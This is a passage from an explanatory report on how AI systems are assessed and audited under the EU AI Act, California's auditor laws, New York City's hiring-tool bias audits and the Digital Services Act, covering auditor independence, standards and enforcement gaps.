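The Omnibus also made the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for some assessments before sale. Under the new Article 75(1e), these are assessments of high-risk systems that the Office supervises and that need third-party assessment. The systems it supervises are mainly those built on a general-purpose model by the company or corporate group that developed the model, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If a model developer used its own model to build software that infers callers' emotions from their voices, and no complete standards existed, the AI Office would be responsible for the assessment.

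The Commission must entrust the assessment to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and it can immediately withdraw the task from a body that performs it inadequately. The Commission apparently also chooses the body, whereas a provider of biometric systems can normally choose its own. If so, a provider could not look for the most lenient assessor, but the assessor would still depend on providers for its income because they pay it directly.

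Few systems are likely to qualify, because for companies that build on their own models, the rule excludes AI in Annex I products and leaves only biometric systems. The arrangement is also awkward because if an approved system later caused harm, the AI Office would have to investigate a product it had been responsible for assessing. A market surveillance authority that assesses face recognition for the police is in the same position.

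### How standards decide the route, and where they stand

Providers do not have to follow a harmonised standard, but for face recognition and the toy robot, that choice determines whether an outside assessor must examine the system. For the recruitment tool, it affects only how the provider shows compliance.

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations, write the standards at the Commission's request. Their joint AI committee prepares a draft, national members and other interested parties comment on it in a stage called the enquiry, and the members normally hold a formal vote. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Following the standard gives a presumption of conformity only after it has been cited.

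Work on the standards is well behind schedule. A timetable from the Council of the EU shows that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, later moved to August 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that, as an exceptional measure to save time, they would skip the formal vote on a standard if the enquiry is positive. They deal with the comments in the next version, so the first version may contain mistakes that commenters have already pointed out.

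EN 18286, the first standard to arrive, covers quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it. A provider of face recognition cannot avoid a notified body by following EN 18286 alone, because Article 43 requires standards on the system itself, such as its accuracy and cybersecurity. The quality system is a separate duty of the company.

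Those standards are still drafts. A fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in development. In June 2026, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gave January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard, and its *prEN 18229-1* gave 30 May 2027 for the standard on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286. At that pace, it would cite the logging standard at the end of August 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems start to apply on 2 December. If publication were delayed by four months, every provider of new face recognition systems would at first need a notified body, unless the Commission adopted common specifications in time.

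### Private standards and public rights

Critics object that private organisations end up deciding questions about fundamental rights. Suppose the system at the railway station wrongly matches one in 10,000 passengers from one ethnic group and one in 1,000 from another. If 50,000 people from each group pass the cameras every day, the system produces 5 false alerts for the first group and 50 for the second. Whether a tenfold difference is tolerable is a question about discrimination, but the provider will look for the answer in a technical standard. The decision is then made by the committee that wrote the standard or, if the standard contains no limit, by the provider.

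Corporate Europe Observatory, an organisation that monitors lobbying, complained about the process to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the organisation pointed out that CEN and CENELEC don't have to publish their participants' names or meeting minutes, and argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balanced mix of interests. The European Ombudsman's case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, records a decision on 25 November 2026 that there was no maladministration. Two days later, however, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked for a more open process.

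Defenders can point out that the standards bodies have technical knowledge that legislators lack, that the enquiry is open to outsiders, and that the committee has set up a task group on inclusiveness. The Commission also reviews each standard before citing it. But that review checks the standard against the Act, which contains very little on acceptable risk. Skipping the formal vote removes another chance to object.

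It seems sensible to leave methods of measurement to the standards bodies, since how to photograph test subjects in poor light and how many comparisons a reliable error rate needs are engineering questions. But a public institution should decide how large a difference between ethnic groups the law will tolerate. The Commission could do so through common specifications, for which it would be politically accountable.

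### Knowledge, cost and conflicts of interest

The best argument for self-assessment is that the provider knows its system. Its engineers remember which data they left out and which test they repeated until it passed, while an outsider may have only the technical documentation. Self-assessment is also faster. If outside assessment were required, a company that substantially modifies its software several times a year would have to wait for a notified body each time and might postpone a useful correction to avoid the delay.

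The cost of using a notified body is harder to judge. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. A company with 500 customers could recover the higher figure by charging each about €81 more, whereas a start-up with three customers would need almost €13,500 from each. The estimate covers compliance in general, and a provider that assesses itself must also write the documentation and run the tests, so the figure doesn't show how much a notified body would add. The original Act let small and medium-sized companies use a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies must accept, and the Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger companies.

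The main argument against self-assessment is the conflict of interest. Suppose that, a week before launch, the provider of the recruitment tool finds that applicants over 55 receive lower scores than equally qualified younger ones. The managers who promised the launch date may also decide whether the problem is serious enough to stop the launch. A notified body has no stake in the launch, although it may want the provider's business again next year, so outside assessment reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. It also gives buyers more information, because an employer can't tell from a provider's declaration how thorough the checks were.

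Liability gives providers some reason to be careful. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the CE marking doesn't protect a company from claims over a defective product. But liability works only if people discover they have been harmed. The family of a patient whose stroke went undetected may well find out and sue, while a rejected applicant rarely can, because they see only their own rejection. On this reasoning, the recruitment tool needs an outside check more than some products that already get one.

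According to the Act's preamble, outside assessment should remain limited at first because existing certifiers have experience in product safety, and other AI systems pose different kinds of risk. The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to the other uses in Annex III without a new act of Parliament and Council. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

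The Commission will have trouble finding out how well internal control works if hardly anyone outside the companies sees the assessments. A random sample would be better evidence than complaints and incident reports. If market surveillance authorities re-examined 100 randomly chosen self-assessed recruitment tools and found serious faults in 20, the Commission could estimate that about 13% to 29% of all such tools had serious faults. It could then compare that share with the results for systems that notified bodies had approved.

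## Appointing assessors and keeping them independent

A notified body can keep a face recognition system off the EU market by refusing it a certificate. Before giving a company that power, a public authority must check whether the company's staff understand such systems and whether it has a stake in the result. California has also written rules for AI auditors, but they have no comparable power. In both places, the assessed company normally chooses and pays its assessor. This arrangement worked badly when researchers tested it in pollution control.

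### How a company becomes a notified body

Suppose a Dutch company that has tested radio equipment for years wants to assess face recognition systems. Under Article 29 of the AI Act, it applies to the Dutch notifying authority and describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it considers itself competent to judge. It attaches a certificate from the national accreditation body if it has one. Otherwise, it must supply other evidence that lets the authority verify its competence.

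The authority checks the company against Article 31. The company needs enough technical, legal, scientific and administrative staff with experience of the relevant AI systems, of data, and of the Act's requirements. It may subcontract some tasks if the provider agrees, but its own staff must know enough to judge the subcontractor's work. It also needs liability insurance, suitable cybersecurity and procedures for protecting providers' confidential information.

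Article 31 also requires the company to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. For example, a company that helped a provider write its technical documentation can't later approve it. But Article 31 lets the provider pay the fee, and it doesn't limit how much of a notified body's income may come from one client.

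If the company passes, the authority designates it and notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relies on other evidence. The company may start work as a notified body only if nobody objects. If somebody does, the Commission decides whether the authorisation is justified. The Commission also gives each notified body an identification number and publishes a list of the bodies.

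The authority must keep monitoring the body and investigate if it has reason to doubt that the body still meets the requirements. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can also investigate, and can act itself if the member state does not. Withdrawal also affects providers that relied on the body in good faith. The authority must have the body cancel or suspend any certificates it should not have issued. Other certificates can stay valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

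Much depends on whether the authority is willing to be strict with a local company. A certificate issued in one member state is valid in all of them, and providers can normally choose a notified body from any country, so one lenient authority can affect people in the other 26. Those countries have two weeks to object, which gives them little time to find a weakness the first authority missed.

### A single application and 22 codes

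Many companies that might assess AI already hold designations under EU product laws. The Digital Omnibus is meant to spare them some repetition. A company seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and undergo one assessment, but only if the product law offers such a procedure. The amending regulation gives the medical device laws as examples. A company already designated for both toys and lifts needs to apply only once under the AI Act, and it can reuse documents from its earlier designations.

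Notified bodies for products also received a temporary power to assess the AI in those products. They can use it only if an authority has checked them against the main parts of Article 31 on independence and competence, and they must apply for full AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. The preamble describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If so, it ends about six months before the high-risk rules for products start to apply on 2 August 2028. The article itself sets only a deadline for applying, so it's unclear whether a body that applies on time can keep assessing AI while it waits for a decision.

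The Omnibus also added Annex XIV, a list of 22 codes that define which AI systems a notified body may assess. Eleven codes correspond to product laws, three to types of biometric system, and eight to AI technologies. An authority can combine them:

- For software that looks for strokes in brain scans, a body needs AIP 0111 (medical devices) and AIH 0204 (systems that process images and video).
- For face recognition at a railway station, it needs AIB 0201 (remote biometric identification) and AIH 0204.
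- For software that infers callers' emotions from their voices and runs on a general-purpose model, it needs AIB 0203 (emotion recognition) and AIH 0301 (generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models).

The codes should prevent a company with expertise in lifts from using a general AI designation to certify medical software, but they are still broad. AIH 0401 covers "other emerging AI technologies", including AI agents, so an authority would have to judge whether an applicant could competently assess technologies that may have little in common. The Commission can add or change codes as the technology develops. There is no code for recruitment software because its providers assess it themselves, so the Commission would need to add one if it extended outside assessment to recruitment.

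### DEKRA's accreditation

In March 2026, DEKRA (2026), a large testing and certification company, announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for AI biometric systems under the AI Act. DEKRA said it was the first company with such an accreditation. The accreditation covers remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, the three types that later received codes in Annex XIV.

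DEKRA also announced that it was "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on these systems. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported that DEKRA was the first officially authorised organisation. But accreditation alone does not make a company a notified body, and DEKRA's announcement mentions neither a designation by a notifying authority nor a notification to the Commission.

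If a provider paid an accredited company that was not yet a notified body to examine its face recognition system, the certificate would not satisfy Article 43. The provider should first check that the company is on the Commission's list and that its codes cover the system. Accreditation is still useful because it gives the authority evidence of the company's competence and shortens the period for objections from two months to two weeks.

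### Bodies that certify AI management systems

A company can also seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control how it develops or uses AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, and accreditation bodies can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent.

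ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of all kinds of management systems. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier may not sell consultancy on management systems. It must visit its clients at least once a year after the initial audit, and clients must renew their certificates every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI. The certifier's auditors, and the people who review their findings, need knowledge of AI systems and their risks, and the certifier must allow enough time for the audit.

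Assessors who don't understand AI may be satisfied by good records and miss a bad test. An auditor who has worked only on information security might confirm that a hospital keeps careful records of its data, but overlook that it tested its stroke software on the same patients whose scans it had used for training. The software would seem more accurate than it is.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, even from a competent auditor, covers the organisation's procedures and doesn't show that any particular system meets the AI Act. Following ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't make a certifier a notified body. For a buyer comparing suppliers, the certificate is mainly evidence that somebody outside the company has examined how it manages AI.

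### California's two laws

California signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary state designation for expert assessors, while AB 1405 requires anyone who performs certain audits to register.

Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028. According to the enacted text reproduced by GovBuddy, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market price, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity.

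No company has to hire an IVO, but a developer worried about lawsuits might pay for an audit anyway. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined it under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant evidence, although it doesn't settle the case.

AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The definition would cover an audit of whether a developer's controls meet the requirements of SB 53, but not a test of a chatbot's skill at chess.

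To register, auditors have to describe their services, list any accreditations and submit the procedure they follow. The statute does not make the agency test their competence first. Instead, it imposes duties that apply during each audit, and the agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor that breaks them. The text on CalMatters includes these rules:

- Auditors may not have financial or other ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although they may accept reasonable pay for the audit.
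- They may not audit a process or system that they helped to design or operate.
- They may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the company's employee in the previous 12 months.
- They must report what they could not examine, including any important gaps in their access or evidence.
- They must keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years.

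Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company until 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore apply to the company days after signing a favourable report. The shorter ban gives much less protection, because the prospect of a job can influence an auditor before anyone mentions it.

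### Fragmentation and Virginia's study

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both laws. It argued that California was creating its own system of auditing and standards while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026), and warned of "a separate regime that adds fragmentation" (MLex, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws, although they would prefer federal standards.

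TechNet, another industry group, had made a more detailed version of this argument against an earlier draft of SB 813. In comments reproduced in a California State Assembly analysis, it pointed to a proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut and warned that companies could face technically incompatible best practices. Much of that objection no longer applies, because the final law has the state designate assessors instead of writing safety standards for AI systems. The agency must also, as far as practicable, follow existing auditing standards and accept audits companies have already obtained under similar requirements.

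Some duplication would remain if other states copied California. A laboratory working in ten states might have to file ten applications and follow ten sets of conflict-of-interest rules. A large accounting firm could manage this easily, but a laboratory with eight employees might not apply in some states. But waiting for a national standard would leave buyers with little protection against unqualified people who call themselves AI auditors.

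According to VPAP (2026), a site that tracks Virginia politics, a bill introduced in the state in January 2026 would have required IVOs to apply for a licence from the Virginia Information Technologies Agency, which would also have audited them. Legislators ordered a study instead. The Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* required the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to report by 1 November 2026 on matters including the cost of a framework for IVOs. If the commission recommended such a framework, it also had to examine whether licensing was feasible and whether a state agency could manage it.

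Licensing would let a state reject incompetent assessors before they start work, whereas California's register relies mostly on complaints afterwards. But the licensing agency would need enough expertise to judge the applicants, and a demanding licence could leave only a few large firms in the market.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

An assessor that rejects a client's product may lose the client. If a laboratory has three clients that each pay €40,000 a year, losing one costs it a third of its income. The laboratory's managers know this, so they may feel pressure to approve a product even if the client never threatens to leave.

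The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to run a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

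In the control group, factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other factories, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned the auditors at random.
- They paid them a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors in the control group, who worked under the ordinary system, reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, which includes soot and dust, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors working under the new arrangements were 80% less likely to report that a factory complied when it did not.

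The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions. This effect is modest relative to the usual differences between factories, but it required no change to the legal limits.

Some auditors worked in both groups, and they reported more accurately when the factory was not choosing and paying them, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the false reports. Because the researchers introduced several changes together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without repeat measurements, for example, might have achieved much less.

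The lesson applies most directly to repeatable AI tests. A second laboratory could give the same face recognition system the same photographs and compare the error rates, probably more easily than an engineer can repeat a measurement on a chimney whose smoke changes by the hour. Checking whether an assessor was right to call a provider's risk management adequate would be harder. Two honest assessors could disagree, so paying the first a bonus for agreeing with the second might reward conformity more than accuracy.

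### The breast implants that nobody tested

Independence doesn't help much if the assessor never looks at the right thing. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice. It did not inspect PIP's business records or test the implants.

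French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 because PIP was insolvent by then. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't buying enough of the approved silicone.

The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what medical device law required of a notified body. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, decided in February 2017, the Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The Court also confirmed that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, but held that national law governs when patients can claim damages from them.

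National courts then reached different results. In June 2017, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other patients. Someone harmed by a badly assessed AI system could face similar uncertainty.

The judgment also left a practical gap, because an assessor had to investigate once it had grounds for suspicion but was unlikely to find any if it announced every visit and never tested a product. The EU addressed this in its 2017 medical device regulation, which introduced unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests of product samples. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits and allows further tests, but it doesn't require any visit to be unannounced.

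An AI provider could deceive its assessor much as PIP did, by submitting a carefully tested model and selling a cheaper one. To guard against this, the assessor could record a digital fingerprint of the approved model, a short code calculated from its files, and compare it with the fingerprint of the version that customers use. If even one file had changed, the codes would differ. The comparison would take minutes, but the assessor would need access to the version on sale.

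### Which safeguards prevent which problems

Lawmakers have several ways to protect an assessor's judgement, and each deals with a different weakness.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on result-dependent fees | A company pays more for a favourable result | The assessor fears losing next year's contract |
| Random assignment | A company looks for the most lenient assessor | The chosen assessor is careless or lacks the right expertise |
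| Pooled payment | An assessor depends on one client's money | Companies that finance the pool influence the people who run it |
| Rotation | An assessor grows too close to a client or relies on its repeat business | The new assessor misses problems that the old one knew about |
| Repeat checks | An assessor invents results or works carelessly | The checker makes the same mistake, or the question has no clear answer |
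| Liability | An assessor ignores harm for which it may later have to pay | Nobody discovers the harm or can prove what caused it |

A ban on fees that depend on the assessment's result is easy to enforce because an authority can read the contract. California's SB 813 includes one. Article 31 of the AI Act doesn't explicitly ban such fees, but they would be hard to reconcile with its impartiality requirement. A ban alone does little about the problem in Gujarat, where auditors had reason to please factories that could replace them.

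Random assignment and pooled payment address that problem more directly, and they work best together. If an authority chose the assessor but the provider still paid it directly, the provider could delay or dispute payment. Pooled payment alone would still let the provider keep choosing the most lenient assessor. According to the California State Assembly analysis, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that evaluators of advanced AI receive government or pooled funding so that they wouldn't depend financially on any one developer. A public authority would have to control such a fund, because evaluators would still depend on developers as a group if developers could cut its budget after a critical report.

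Assigning assessors at random also requires enough competent ones. If only two notified bodies had the codes for a certain system and one of them had advised its provider, only one would be left. An authority could still use a limited form of the method by excluding bodies with conflicts and drawing at random from the rest.

Rotation has a similar drawback. A new assessor needs weeks to understand the system, while one in its fourth year with a provider may know which engineer to ask about a missing test. Under the EU's 2017 medical device regulation, a lead auditor generally could not work on the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, but the manufacturer could keep the same notified body. This compromise limits personal loyalty without discarding everything the notified body has learned, though the body still has a financial reason to keep the client.

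Where assessors choose their own tests and clients choose their assessors, the most useful addition is probably for an authority to repeat some of the tests. Suppose an assessor has issued 50 certificates, and five of them rest on invented test results. If the authority repeats the tests for ten randomly chosen certificates, it has about a 69% chance of including at least one of the five. The assessor doesn't know which certificates the authority will choose, so it has a reason to be careful with all of them.

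Holding assessors liable costs the public little until somebody is harmed, and it encourages them to investigate suspicious signs. But insurance covers part of their losses, and a case can take a decade.

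## Auditing hiring tools and online platforms: what existing audit laws have achieved

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so nobody knows how well the assessments they require will work. But New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required yearly audits of the largest online platforms since about the same time. Under both laws, the company that needs the audit normally chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. In New York, few employers seem to publish an audit. The platforms publish theirs, but it's often hard to tell what a good result means.

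### Who needs a bias audit in New York City

Local Law 144 prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guide to the law, makes employers and agencies responsible for the audit, not the tool's developer. The developer may still hire an auditor and share the results with its customers.

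The department enforces the law but doesn't approve auditors. An auditor must be impartial and must have had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. The auditor also must not work for the employer or the developer, or have a significant financial interest in either.

The employer must publish a summary of the results, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category and the number whose category is unknown. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The law protects only people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. It does not cover software that searches a database of CVs for people to invite to apply, even if that software excludes all women from its results.

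### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

The main result of a bias audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 27 of 150 women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 18%. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so men get a ratio of 1.00 and women get:

18% / 30% = 0.60

Auditors do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. They don't have to do it for age or disability, so an audit could miss a tool that gives low scores to everyone over 55.

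The law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. American employment lawyers often use the "four-fifths rule", a federal rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination. The tool in the example has a ratio of 0.60, well below that threshold, but Local Law 144 allows the employer to publish the result and keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's human rights commission.

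When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 105 of 200 men and 95 of 200 women score above the median. The women's rate is then 0.90 times the men's. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's interview rate is 0.33 times the men's.

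### Small samples and missing data

In a small group, one person can change the result. If a tool selects 30% of the most successful group and 3 of 10 Asian women, the women's ratio is 1.00, but it falls to 0.67 if the tool selects only 2 of the 10. Even with the 350 applicants in the first example, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.60 runs from about 0.40 to 0.90, so the tool's long-run ratio could plausibly be above or below 0.80. The department has set no requirement for statistical significance.

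Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In an audit of 350 people, this excludes groups of six or fewer, which is reasonable. In an audit of 100,000 people, it could exclude a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable calculation. A minimum number of people would have been a better threshold than a percentage.

Many applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity. Suppose the tool in the first example also assessed 50 women who left the question blank. If it selected 21 of them, the true rate for women is 48 of 200, or 24%, and the ratio is 0.80. If it selected only three, the rate is 15% and the ratio is 0.50. The employer would publish 0.60 in both cases. The city doesn't let auditors infer missing sex or ethnicity data, for instance from names. The ban is defensible because such guesses are often wrong, but it makes the number of unknowns almost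 as important as the ratio.

An employer with too little data can use test data, for which the department has set no standards, or combine its records with those of other employers that use the same tool. Combining records makes the sample larger but can conceal a problem at one employer:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |
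| Employer B | 30 of 100 (30%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 130 of 300 (43%) | 115 of 300 (38%) | 0.88 |

Employer B can rely on the combined audit because it contributed its own data. Its applicants would see a ratio of 0.88.

These choices are largely up to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave open how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software for Local Law 144 audits at their company, Eticas.ai, which sells these audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they list data reliability and the range of demographic groups among the matters that other cities and states should handle better.

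### What 155 students found

In autumn 2023, researchers had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits. The students acted like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. They reported in *Null Compliance* (2024) that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice for candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

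The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The city applies the law to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score, 35% on an interview and 25% on references needs an audit. A second employer that uses the same tool but counts the score for 30% and the interview for 45% doesn't. Nobody outside the second company can check those percentages, and a manager can change them to avoid an audit.

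The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. They may well have been right, but nobody could verify this from public information.

The study's sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it included few warehouses and restaurants. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The count dates from the law's first months, and publication may have become more common since.

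Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and one employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students started looking. Employers were most likely holding back bad results, though the researchers couldn't prove it. If so, the published ratios are a poor guide to the tools that employers actually use.

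Employers have a financial reason not to publish. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year-long violation, while a low published ratio could help applicants win much more than that in a discrimination case. A pass mark would solve part of this problem only if somebody also checked the employers that published nothing.

*Null Compliance* recommends defining the covered tools by their purpose, regardless of how much weight employers say they give them, and collecting the audits in one public place. The EU AI Act already classifies hiring software by its purpose, but it requires less publication than New York's law does. The provider's test results stay in technical documentation that applicants can't see.

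The law may have had some effect that the count doesn't capture. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. Whether that helped applicants is unknown, because employers don't have to publish the same ratios for human recruiters.

### The Comptroller's check on the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,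 NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results.

Nobody has confirmed the 17 possible violations, but such a large difference between the two reviews suggests the first was superficial. The department had a workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it used neither. All 32 companies had published something, so neither review covered employers that should have commissioned an audit and didn't.

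The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline. Three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

The department's commissioner at the time told the city council in June 2025 that it had received few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Few complaints would be a good sign if applicants knew which tools had assessed them and the hotline worked. Without those conditions, the low number is almost no evidence either way.

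*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it may do so and rarely does. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources, and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

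That may change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* requires further research on how such tools affect employees.

### Risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act

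The DSA's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must assess the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. They must also keep the supporting documents for their assessments for at least three years and give them to the authorities on request.

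An independent auditor then checks, at least once a year, whether the company has met its duties under the DSA. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", a term from financial auditing that means a high level of confidence but not certainty. The company pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must not audit it for more than ten years in a row. New York's law has no comparable limits.

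The auditor gives one of three opinions, as *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) sets out from the text of the DSA:

- "positive"
- "positive with comments"
- "negative"

Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry them out or justifies not doing so. Under the Commission's detailed rules, a negative conclusion about any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with one faulty form therefore gets the same overall opinion as a platform that fails to protect children, and readers have to check the conclusions on each duty to tell them apart.

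The auditor decides how much to test by estimating three risks, which *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) found in the Commission's draft of those rules. Inherent risk is the chance of a breach if the platform had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the platform's controls fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Suppose the first is 50% and the second is 40%. To keep the chance of overlooking a breach to 5%, the auditor's tests may miss at most a quarter of the breaches that remain:

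0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.05

If the auditor instead accepted the platform's assurance that its controls fail only 10% of the time, the product of the first two risks would already be 5%. By this calculation, the auditor could approve the platform without testing anything.

Rare problems are also hard to find by sampling, a subject that *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines in detail. If one post in 1,000 is illegal, a random sample of 1,000 posts has about a 37% chance of containing none. An auditor can find more illegal posts by sampling those that users have reported, but that sample doesn't show how common illegal content is on the platform.

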